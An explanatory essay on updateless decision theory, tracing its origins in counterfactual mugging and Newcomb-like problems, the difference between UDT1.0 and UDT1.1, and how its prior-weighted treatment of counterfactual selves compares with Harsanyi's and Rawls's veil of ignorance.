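# Updateless decision theory as evenhanded precommitment, and how much information it presupposes

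## What problem was updateless decision theory built to solve?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai first set out in 2009. An agent that follows it acts on the plan it would have chosen before it observed anything, even when it has since learned that the plan will only make it worse off. The case for UDT starts from a defect in the two standard theories of choice. In some situations, an agent that follows either of them would want to prevent itself in advance from making a choice that the same theory will later recommend.

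### The two standard theories

Most decision theorists hold that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $50 is worth $5 in expectation, so an agent whose utility equals the number of dollars it has would buy the ticket for $4 but not for $6. Dollars stand in for utility in all the problems below.

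An agent's probabilities change as it learns. Suppose someone draws two balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones, without putting the first ball back. Before the draw, the agent's probability that the second ball is red is 1/2, which is its prior. If the agent sees that the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine balls are red, so the probability falls to 4/9, which is its posterior. Updating means replacing the prior with the posterior and setting aside whatever the observation rules out, which here is every sequence that begins with a white ball. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. For example, someone betting on the second ball could have a policy of betting on white if the first ball is red and on red if it is white.

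Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an action a, for an agent that has observed x, as

EU(a) = Σ P(a → o; x) × U(o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o. U(o) is the utility of o, and P(a → o; x) is the probability that o would come about if the agent did a after observing x. The rival theories share this formula but disagree about what the arrow, "would come about if", means.

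In evidential decision theory (EDT), the arrow stands for ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the outcome given that the agent does a. An EDT agent therefore picks the act that would be the best news about the outcome. In causal decision theory (CDT), only the act's effects count. A CDT agent imagines changing its act and the effects of that act while everything else stays the same.

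Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has put $1,000 in a transparent box. She has also put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing in it otherwise. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because the expected payoff given that choice is $990,000, compared with $11,000 given taking both. A CDT agent takes both, reasoning that the $1,000,000 is already there or already absent, and that taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way.

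The smoking lesion problem is a reason not to conclude that EDT is the better theory overall. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A plain EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes because abstaining cannot remove a lesion, and Yudkowsky and Soares side with CDT here.

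Despite their differences, both theories use the same x in the formula. The agent first updates on its observations and then ranks its actions using the posterior.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov built a problem on that common feature in *Counterfactual Mugging*, which he posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in March 2009. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices and never lies, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin and, because the coin landed tails, is asking the agent for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails.

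Before the toss, the comparison between the two policies is easy:

- Pay if asked: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse if asked: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

Nesov's agent chooses after the toss, when the probability of heads has fallen to zero, so the $10,000 no longer adds to the expected value of paying. Paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. A CDT agent refuses because paying would cause nothing good. An EDT agent also refuses, because paying would be evidence only that it was $100 poorer.

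The obvious reasons for paying Omega the $100 do not apply here. Omega will never return, so the payment cannot be an investment in later dealings. The agent also cannot justify paying by appealing to a richer copy of itself in another world of many-worlds quantum mechanics, because Nesov stipulates a deterministic coin that lands the same way in nearly all of those worlds. With some notice, the agent could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega, which would have made paying the cheaper option. But it first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

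Nesov was not the first to think of a case like this. The *Timeline of decision theory*, which Issa Rice began, lists a May 2007 blog post in which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described conversations with Joshua Von Korff, then a physics student. In Von Korff's story, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day, and the god gives a gold coin only to someone who would have given a beggar a penny. Before knowing which one they will meet, a traveller does better by planning to give the penny, even though giving it gains them nothing once they have met the beggar.

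People's reactions to such stories depend a good deal on the wording. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, Yudkowsky has argued that most people agree to pay once Omega is a regular part of the world and known for making such offers.

### When an agent would bind itself

The agent prefers one choice before the toss and another after it. LessWrong's entry on UDT calls this dynamic inconsistency and describes it as the fundamental problem the theory is meant to deal with. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if, in some cases, it would strictly prefer to commit early to a different choice from the one it would make in the moment.

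The familiar examples concern impatience. Economists often model people as hyperbolic discounters, for whom $100 in one week may be as good as $200 in two weeks, although $200 in a year and a week looks much better than $100 in a year. Such people decide in the evening to get up early, then turn off the alarm in the morning and stay in bed. Exponential discounting avoids this problem because the relative value of two rewards stays the same as both get closer. It doesn't help with counterfactual mugging, where the agent values money just as much after the coin toss as before and only its knowledge has changed.

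A natural remedy is for the agent to precommit, fixing its later action in advance so that it carries the action out even if it would by then prefer otherwise. How early it must be able to precommit depends on the decision theory it follows. Suppose that Omega predicts what the agent will do by scanning it at some moment and running a simulation from the scan.

A CDT agent that can commit before the scan will commit to paying. The scan will pick up the commitment, so committing causes the simulated agent to pay too, which gives an expected value of $4,950, compared with nothing for refusing. If the agent can commit only after the scan, it will decline to, even if it doesn't know how the coin will land, because it can no longer influence the simulation. Let p be the probability that the simulated agent pays. A commitment to pay is then worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × p × $10,000, and a commitment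 to refuse is worth ½ × p × $10,000. Refusing is worth $50 more whatever p is.

An EDT agent is willing to commit to paying until it learns the coin's result, even if it has already been scanned. Before then, it treats its commitment as strong evidence of what the simulation does, so its expected payoff is $4,950 if it commits to paying and roughly nothing if it commits to refusing.

| When the chance to commit comes | CDT agent | EDT agent |
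|---|---|---|
| Before Omega scans the agent | Commits to pay | Commits to pay |
| After the scan, before the agent learns the coin's result | Refuses | Commits to pay |
| After the agent learns that the coin landed tails | Refuses | Refuses |

The EDT column depends on the usual assumption that the agent sees its choice as correlated with the simulation. Both columns also depend on the agent being certain that it is not the simulation. If the agent thinks it might be, its current choice may determine whether Omega pays out $10,000, and CDT and EDT can then reach the same answer as UDT, according to LessWrong. Philosophers call this anthropic reasoning, meaning reasoning about which of several possible observers one is.

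CDT shows the same dependence on timing in problems without a coin. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. A programmer who can alter the agent after the copying should make it defect, as CDT correctly implies, because the copy will not change with it. If she writes the program before the copying, she does better to make the agent cooperate, because the copy will inherit whatever she writes. But if she builds the agent to follow CDT, both it and its copy will defect when they play.

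A CDT agent's willingness to commit does at least depend on whether the commitment would help it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering the agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem and one to give up smoking in the lesion problem. The agent eagerly accepts the first, provided it takes effect before the prediction, but rejects the second, which would not improve its chances of survival. Some causal decision theorists see no defect here. Yudkowsky and Soares give the examples of Simon Burgess and James Joyce, who accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time.

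### When the later choice decides whether the situation arises

In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for the money after tails no matter what kind of agent it faces. In other problems, the agent's later choice also affects whether the agent ever gets to make that choice.

The best-known example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values its life at $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying, and an EDT agent, which already knows it is safe, sees paying only as evidence that it will have less money. Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay,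 and the driver will almost certainly leave them there.

If the driver's judgement is 99% reliable in both directions, an agent that will pay has a 99% chance of paying $1,000 and a 1% chance of death, for an expected loss of $10,990. An agent that will not pay has an expected loss of $990,000. LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* says the problem is odd because the sacrifice comes after the benefit it secures. Counterfactual mugging is harder because the agent who pays Omega after tails has received nothing, whereas the hitchhiker who pays has already reached the city alive.

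The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher's 2006 work, has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem. Both boxes are see-through. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. CDT and EDT agents who see two full boxes take both, so they seldom see two full boxes. Given advance notice, both kinds of agent would commit to leaving the $1,000, and an EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what the boxes hold. Many people who would pay the driver in the hitchhiker problem would take both boxes here. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains the difference, because the hitchhiker story involves death in the desert and a betrayed rescuer, while this one involves only a visible pile of cash.

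Sometimes an agent does better if it is disposed to refuse to pay. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who can perfectly predict a stock-trading program and has written a virus that will cost both him and the program at least $150 million unless the program sends him $100 million within a day. He will release the virus only if he is quite sure the program will pay. Once the virus is released, a program that follows CDT pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. A program that would refuse never receives the demand, because the researcher predicts the refusal and doesn't release the virus.

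### The origin of the theory

In July 2009, Yudkowsky's post *Timeless Decision Theory* reported a partial answer, a theory of that name (TDT) that dealt with Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and Parfit's hitchhiker without requiring precommitment. He had not written the theory up, and doing so was not a priority. The same post described counterfactual mugging with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. Yudkowsky thought the agent obviously had to pay, but admitted he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, and then act on that decision despite knowing, but he could not turn this idea into an algorithm.

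Dai had been approaching a similar idea through anthropic reasoning. He recalled in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that this first led him to think in an "updateless" direction, and he later described an email he sent to a mailing list in March 2006 as a "proto-UDT". His *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, as well as how to decide anything if all possible worlds exist, and Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what probability someone should give to a coin having landed heads when she wakes without knowing whether she has woken before.

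On 13 August 2009 Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He wrote that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon, so he had tried to combine some of the forum's ideas with a few of his own into a theory less prone to paradox. He framed the problem as one for an AI that can read its own source code and has to choose an output. His first worked example is counterfactual mugging, in which the agent hands over the $100 because its algorithm never drops the other result of the coin toss from its calculation. The name appeared within a week, when Yudkowsky wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems with "their updateless decision theory". Yudkowsky's own paper on TDT followed in 2010.

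## How does an updateless agent choose?

Turning "act on the plan that looked best in advance" into a procedure requires specifying what counts as a consequence of a choice and whether the agent chooses a single action or a whole policy. In UDT1.0, Dai's first version of the theory, the agent chooses an action, while in UDT1.1, his second, it chooses a policy.

### The agent and the world as programs

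In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent is a program, S. Its input X is a string of bits holding all of the agent's memories and everything it has sensed, and its output Y is the decision. The agent can't find the right decision by running S, because the aim is to work out what S should be.

Dai asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of some other string Z. Some programs call S, meaning that they run it and use its answer. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y, and may then act differently than it would have with Z. An agent that knows how such a program works can trace the difference through the rest of the run.

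Other programs depend on S without calling it. One might contain different code that always returns the same output as S, or just the first bit of it. If S returns Y, that also determines what this code returns. Dai calls such effects logical consequences. They need no causal link, just as two calculators agree about 7 × 8 although neither affects the other.

Dai treats the physical world as another program, one that runs S wherever the agent is making its decision. Wanting something to happen in the world then means wanting this world program to run in a certain way. The agent finds the places where the world program depends on S's answer to X, and picks the answer that makes the program run in the way it most prefers. Dai noted that nobody knows how to translate a person's actual preferences into preferences about a program.

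Since an agent can't be sure which program describes its universe, S comes with a list of world programs, P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function over how they all run. In simple cases, this is a probability for each program and a utility for each way it could run. The general version also lets the agent care about combinations, for example by wanting an event to happen in P1 only if it doesn't happen in P2. Dai suggested that the list should by default cover every mathematical structure, because we can't rule out that all of them physically exist.

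For each possible output Y, the agent estimates how likely the list of programs is to run in each possible way if S returns Y on input X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. No agent can work out every logical consequence of its choice, so Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities.

### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging with heads and tails swapped, so Omega asks for the $100 after heads and pays the $10,000 after tails. The world program takes the coin result as input and starts the agent with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, the program runs as follows.

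| Coin | What the world program does | Final balance if S("heads") is "give $100" | Final balance if S("heads") is anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Calls S with the input "heads" and takes $100 if S gives it | $0 | $100 |
| Tails | Runs Omega's prediction of S("heads") and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100" | $10,100 | $100 |

The agent gives each row a weight of ½. Paying is therefore worth $5,050 and refusing is worth $100, so paying has the same $4,950 advantage as in Nesov's version.

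Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor. Suppose that choosing to pay raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by d. Paying costs $100 in the heads row and adds d × $10,000 in the tails row, so the agent should pay whenever d is greater than 1%.

In the tails row, the program never requests anything from the agent, and only Omega's prediction connects that row to the agent's decision. If the agent updated on heads, it would drop that row from its calculation and lose its only reason to pay.

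### Why there is no updating step

Dai's procedure gives the same answers as updating in most ordinary problems, so in those problems an agent that never updates still acts as if it had learned from what it observes.

Suppose the agent observes x. Let p be the prior probability of the branches in which it would observe x, V(a) the average utility in those branches if it responds with action a, and W the average utility in all the other branches. By the prior, the value of a is

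p × V(a) + (1 − p) × W

If the agent's response to x makes no difference in the other branches, W is the same for every action. The action with the highest total is then the one with the highest V(a), which an updating agent would also choose. Dai's agent can therefore ignore a world program that never calls S with x and doesn't depend on S's answer to x. It doesn't need to set that program's probability to zero and rescale the others. In counterfactual mugging, W is higher if the agent pays, so the agent can't ignore the other branch.

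In Dai's second example, learning appears without an updating step. The urn again holds five red and five white balls, but this time the world program draws all ten without replacement. Before each draw, it calls S with the list of colours so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball will be red. The program scores each prediction as the base-2 logarithm of the probability S gave to the colour drawn. A prediction of ½ scores −1 either way, while full confidence scores 0 if right and minus infinity if wrong. The agent wants the best average score over all 10! (about 3.6 million) orders in which the balls could be drawn.

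After one red ball, S's answer affects the score only in the orders that start with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is also red. Under logarithmic scoring, the best prediction equals this frequency, so S should return 4/9. The same argument works for every other list of colours, so the best policy is always to return the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. An agent that updated after each draw would get the same probabilities.

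In Dai's sample run, the first seven balls were red, red, white, white, red, red and red. The predictions went from 0.5 to 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, then stayed at zero for the last three balls, which had to be white. The final score was −7.98, the logarithm of 1/252. This policy gets the same score whatever the order, because there are 252 equally likely colour sequences.

S can find these predictions without knowing Bayes' rule. Dai pointed out that S could generate random functions from colour lists to predictions, work out the average score of each, and keep the best one. With enough attempts, it would probably find a function close to the optimum.

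An agent can update its probabilities correctly and still choose a bad plan if its answer also matters in other branches. Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT*, which presents a simplified version of the theory, illustrates this with a puzzle by the forum user Psy-Kosh. Omega puts a million people, who all want the world to survive, in separate rooms and tosses a coin that has a 1/1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks all of them to choose between H and T, and the world survives only if everyone says H. If it lands tails, Omega asks one person chosen at random, and the world survives only if that person says T.

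If everyone plans to say T, the world survives with a probability of 999/1,000. But being asked by Omega is strong evidence for heads, because after tails each person had only a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen. For anyone asked, the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads. If they all reason alike and act on those odds, they say H, and the world survives with a probability of only 1/1,000. Fallenstein accepts the 1,000-to-1 odds as a belief about the coin, but thinks it is a mistake to use them in the expected utility calculation. One commenter, discussing a variant in which the million people are copies of one agent, replied that updating need not lead to H, because each copy should count itself as only partly responsible for a decision that many copies make together.

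### The formulas

In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), Tyrrell McAllister restated both versions of UDT as formal definitions. Their relation to EDT is easiest to see when all three theories use the same symbols. Let h be a complete description of how all the world programs run, U(h) its utility, P the prior and π a policy. As before, x is the observation and a is an action.

- EDT picks the action a with the highest Σ P(h | x, a) × U(h).
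- UDT1.0 picks the action a with the highest Σ P(h | S(x) = a) × U(h).
- UDT1.1 picks the policy π with the highest Σ P(h | S = π) × U(h), and then does π(x).

Each sum runs over every possible history h. The agent takes whatever follows the vertical bar as given when it works out the probabilities. An EDT agent takes as given that x has happened, so it assigns zero probability to every history in which x didn't happen. A UDT1.0 agent assumes only that its program would answer a if it received x. That assumption is compatible with histories in which the program never receives x, including the one in which Omega pays out $10,000.

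In McAllister's notation, the probability in the UDT1.0 formula is M(X, Y, E), where M is Dai's mathematical intuition, X is the input, Y is the output being considered, and E is a list of execution histories, one for each world program. In UDT1.1, the probability becomes M(f, E), where f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and the agent's actual input no longer appears.

### The flaw in UDT1.0

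In many problems, including counterfactual mugging, the agent's decision matters after only one of its possible observations. UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 can differ when it matters after two or more.

Imagine someone tosses a fair coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing. The best plan is to choose $20 in both cases.

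A UDT1.0 agent that sees heads compares its two possible answers to heads. The value of each depends on what it would have said after tails, which it is not choosing at that moment. Suppose it believes there is a probability q that it would have said $20 after tails, and that its present answer doesn't affect this. Saying $20 is then worth 20 × q dollars, and saying $10 is worth 10 × (1 − q). If q is below 1/3, the agent says $10. If it has the matching belief when it sees tails, it also says $10 then. Both beliefs turn out to be accurate, and the agent gets $10 when it could have had $20.

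The agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails face a familiar problem in game theory. They are like two players who can't communicate. They have the same payoff because both judge the result by the same prior, across both branches.

| | Says $20 after tails | Says $10 after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Says $20 after heads | $20 | $0 |
| Says $10 after heads | $0 | $10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Both saying $20 is an equilibrium, but so is both saying $10, because a player who switches to $20 alone gets nothing. UDT1.0 lets each self improve only its own answer, so it can get stuck at $10.

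Jessica Taylor proved a related result about agents without memory in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. She showed that any policy that is best by the prior could be followed by a CDT agent that chooses one action at a time and gets its probabilities from the self-indication assumption (SIA). SIA gives more weight to worlds that contain more instances of the agent. Such an agent could also follow some policies that are not the best.

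Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extended this approach to predictors that don't run copies of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the predictor's simulation will take one box, because doing so is worth $499,500 more in expectation than taking both. For a broad class of problems, they showed how to assign such beliefs so that the policies that are best according to the prior are among those a CDT agent can settle on. This works if the predictor's behaviour changes smoothly as the agent's policy changes, but can fail if it changes abruptly. Here too, the agent may be able to settle on worse policies.

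Agents that learn by trial and error can also settle on the worse option. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that estimate the reward for each action and increasingly choose whichever looks best. In one example, two players get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. The other player draws its action from the same policy as the learner. If the learner's policy settles down, every action it takes must be optimal given the policy itself. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 all meet this condition. The UDT1.0 agent is indifferent between $10 and $20 at that same probability of 1/3.

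A UDT1.0 agent might get out of the $10 equilibrium by reasoning that the same program produces both answers. If it says $20 after heads, it is likely to have said $20 after tails too, which makes $20 the better answer. Dai had assumed that accounting for such connections would always lead to the best overall policy, but in February 2010 he published a counterexample.

In Dai's counterexample, Omega copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything. Copy 1 has to ask what its choosing A would imply about copy 2:

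- If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B. Both options are worth nothing.
- If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both options are worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. Copy 2 goes through the same reasoning and also chooses A, and they get nothing.

A UDT1.0 agent can still win this game if it starts out expecting to choose A as copy 1 and B as copy 2, because each choice is then the best response to the other. But UDT1.0 gives it no reason to hold those beliefs rather than beliefs that would make it lose.

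### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's solution was to have the agent choose a complete mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at its input. A UDT1.1 agent computes the expected utility of every such mapping and picks the best one. It then looks at its input and returns the output that the mapping gives for it.

The $10-or-$20 game has four mappings. Saying $20 after both results is worth $20, saying $10 after both is worth $10, and the two mixed mappings are worth nothing. The agent picks the first, so it says $20 whichever way the coin lands. It never has to guess what its counterfactual self would say, because the mapping covers both answers.

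The game with the copies also has four mappings, but two tie for best. One assigns A to copy 1 and B to copy 2, and the other does the reverse. Since both copies run the same program, they break the tie the same way. If the program picks the first mapping, each copy looks up its own number in it, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

A comment under Dai's 2009 post had already described something close to this. In it, the agent's creator has enough time and computing power to write out a table of the best output for every possible input, and the agent returns the entry for the input it receives. McAllister's definition works much like this, because the agent does the whole calculation before using its input and then only has to remember the winning mapping. The agent compares only the mappings that, for all it knows, it might be implementing. The Alignment Forum's entry *Updateless Decision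 Theory* explains that this allows for an agent with some responses that were fixed in advance and are not under its control.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing a policy is never worse than updating and then choosing an action. A UDT1.1 agent considers the policy an updating agent would follow, among others, and can follow it whenever it is the best. An updating agent cannot always follow the UDT1.1 agent's policy. For example, paying Omega is never its best action once it has seen the coin. They also note that the idea of choosing policies predates UDT. The philosopher David Gauthier advocated it in 1994, and Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied it to an infinite decision problem in 2004. Christopher Meacham proposed a theory similar to Dai's in 2010.

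Under UDT1.1, an agent's two selves coordinate because they have the same program and preferences. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* extends the argument to different players who share a utility function. If they all follow the theory, they get the highest expected utility available, and none of them can gain by deviating. The post concludes that a player can therefore use UDT without assuming that the others do. That seems too strong, since a Nash equilibrium only guarantees that a player can't gain by leaving it while the others stay. For example, if the other player in the $10-or-$20 game has settled on $10, saying $20 earns nothing.

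The argument does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, in which the players value the same outcome differently. Dai thought his counterexample was a bad sign for such cases. If logical connections between choices can't guarantee a good result even when an agent plays against its own copy, they may well fail to when the agents want different things.

### Environments that react to the whole policy

Many problems don't need Dai's world programs. Fallenstein's simplified theory uses a set of possible worlds with prior probabilities, a set of situations in which the agent might have to decide, and the actions available in each situation. An outcome function specifies what happens in each world under each policy, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. One reader pointed out that this setup seems to put all the coin tosses before all the choices, whereas Omega might decide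 whether to toss a coin based on something the agent did.

A more general form lets chance enter at every step. The agent receives one observation at a time, for n steps. The history h is the sequence of observations so far, and the policy π gives an action, π(h), for every history that could occur. The environment e takes the policy and the current history, and gives a probability for each possible next observation. Together, π and e determine how likely each complete history of n observations is. The utility function U gives every complete history a value between 0 and 1, and UDT1.1 becomes

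π* = the policy π with the highest Σ P(h | π, e) × U(h)

where the sum is over complete histories. After any history h, the agent does π*(h).

Here, the next observation can depend on what the agent would do after any history, whereas in an ordinary decision problem it depends only on what has happened so far, including the agent's past actions. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, the first observation is "heads" or "tails". After "heads", the agent's next observation is a payment of $10,000 if the action π assigns to "tails" is "pay". In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent's chance of a lift while it is still in the desert depends on the action π assigns to a later point on the same branch, when the agent is in the city. In the $10-or-$20 game, the payment after either result depends on the actions π assigns to both.

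Because of this generality, choosing actions separately can fail. With four situations and two actions in each, there are 16 policies, and a predictor could assign each a different payoff. The best action in one situation may then depend on what the agent would do in the other three. The agent therefore has to compare whole policies, and as situations are added, there are soon far too many to search.

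Bell and colleagues give a practical example of an environment that responds to a policy. Suppose a self-driving car chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. Careful driving may look better because the reduction in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if a company deploys many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys get even longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The random trial measured the effect of careful driving under a mixed policy, so it didn't show how people would treat a car that always drives carefully.

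Some problems of this kind also require policies that randomise. In Death in Damascus, the agent must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death predicts its policy and goes to the city where he expects it to be. If the agent is certain to choose one of them, it dies. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death can predict the agent's probabilities but not the result of its random choice, so the best policy is to choose each city with a probability of ½, which gives the agent an even chance of survival. An agent that considered only policies with a definite action for every observation would miss this policy.

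*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements a learning agent that compares whole policies in this way. At each step, the agent calculates the expected reward of every policy in a finite set, using a model in which the environment can depend on the policy, as in Newcomb's problem. If its beliefs allow for several environments, it scores each policy by its lowest expected reward among them. It then draws an action from the policy with the highest score, and the simulated environment receives both the action and the policy. Unlike a UDT1.1 agent, which picks one policy at the start, the agent revises its beliefs after each observation and scores the policies again.

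## In what sense does it treat its counterfactual selves equally?

The rule that UDT1.1 uses to score policies can be written branch by branch. If P(b) is the prior probability of branch b, and U(b, π) is the agent's utility there under policy π, the value of the policy is

V(π) = Σ P(b) × U(b, π)

where the sum runs over all the branches. No term in the formula marks which branch is the actual one. In counterfactual mugging, the agent therefore values paying at $4,950 whether it has seen heads or tails. An updateful agent gives a weight of 1 to whichever branch it finds itself in and 0 to the other, so its two selves rank the policies differently.

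The updateless rule is naturally described as equitable or evenhanded, though Nesov and Dai did not use those terms in the posts that introduced the idea. The terms could mean that each branch counts in proportion to its prior probability, that the agent never passes up a chance to help one branch without making the others worse off, or that all branches end up equally well off. UDT satisfies the first meaning and, with one proviso, the second, but it does not aim at equal outcomes.

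### Weight, waste and outcomes

An updateless agent weights each branch by its prior probability rather than equally. If Omega's coin had only a 1 in 200 chance of landing heads, paying would have an expected value of 0.995 × (−$100) + 0.005 × $10,000 = −$49.50, and the agent would refuse. With Nesov's stakes, it pays only if the prior probability of heads is above 1/101.

Those stakes are so lopsided that an agent could pay Omega while caring very little about its counterfactual self. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent values a dollar in the other branch as much as k dollars in its own. It pays whenever k × $10,000 is more than $100, so k only has to exceed 0.01. If Omega's prize were $101, UDT would still recommend paying, for an expected gain of 50 cents, but an agent with k below 0.99 would refuse. The smaller prize is therefore a much stricter test of whether the agent values money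 equally in both branches.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for at least one branch and worse for none. The policy that scores best under the prior is Pareto optimal as long as every branch has a positive weight, because any policy that improved one branch and harmed none would have a higher score. If a branch has a weight of zero, the agent could throw away a million dollars there without lowering its policy's score.

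Avoiding waste does not determine whether to pay in counterfactual mugging. Paying is better for the heads branch and refusing is better for the tails branch, so neither policy is wasteful. But updating can lead to waste when, whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and also gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid after the other result.

| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
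|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |

An updateful agent refuses to pay after either result, because by then its $100 can only help the self that doesn't exist. It gets nothing in either branch, when it could have had $9,900 in both.

UDT does not aim for equal outcomes. In Nesov's version, paying leaves one self $10,100 better off than the other, while refusing leaves both with $0. An agent that wanted to make its worst-off self as well off as possible would refuse. UDT values a policy that yields −100 and 10,000 units of utility in two equally likely branches the same as one that yields 4,950 in each. If the agent's utility rises more slowly as it gets richer, a loss to a poor self will count for more than an equal gain of money to a rich one. But UDT still gives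 no weight to how evenly utility itself is spread across the branches.

### The veil of ignorance

Choosing before one knows how the coin will land resembles choosing behind the "veil of ignorance" in John Rawls's political philosophy. Rawls asked what principles of justice people would agree to if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. They also couldn't assign a probability to being any particular person, as *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2018) explains. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device, but assumed that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Under his assumption, a self-interested person picks the arrangement with the highest average utility.

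UDT is closer to Harsanyi than to Rawls. With a fair coin and two branches, its calculation is the same as Harsanyi's average. Someone in the position Rawls describes could not do this calculation, because they would not know that each branch has probability ½. Rawls thought such people would favour the arrangement that is best for the worst off, which in Nesov's problem means refusing to pay.

Even the comparison with Harsanyi is inexact. He gives each person equal weight, while UDT weights branches by their prior probability, however many people each contains. In the puzzle about the million people in separate rooms, the heads branch has a weight of 1/1,000, even though far more people have to answer there. Another difference is that the updateless agent knows its situation, including that the coin landed tails, but does not let this change the weights. It also keeps its own values, so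 if it cares only about its own money, it will sacrifice some for a counterfactual self but none for a stranger.

Rawls objected that utilitarianism blurs the distinction between persons, because it lets a gain to one person make up for a loss to another. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman discusses Lara Buchak's attempt to free a form of utilitarianism from this objection. Her attempt depends on a version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption, which Weithman considers untenable.

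The objection seems weaker when the two parties are versions of one agent. They have the same past up to the coin toss and the same utility function, so we can easily compare what a dollar is worth to each. In another respect, though, the self who pays Omega is worse placed than the person who loses out in Harsanyi's society. That person can at least point to someone who gained, since everyone in the society exists, whereas after tails nobody has the $10,000. The formula doesn't settle whether the agent then has any reason to stand by the policy.

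### Probabilities as degrees of caring

An updateless agent weights each counterfactual self by the prior probability of its branch, so the weighting is only as fair as the prior. It is not clear what a branch's prior probability means once the agent knows that the branch didn't happen.

Dai considered four readings in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009):

- Only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is.
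- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and probabilities measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities measure how much the agent cares about each one.

Dai thought every reading of the probabilities had a problem with arbitrariness. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. For example, one could assume that the history of the world is the output of a universal computer running a random program. That prior depends on which universal computer one picks, and an agent that has observed nothing has no grounds for picking one over another. Dai leaned towards reading probabilities as degrees of caring, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

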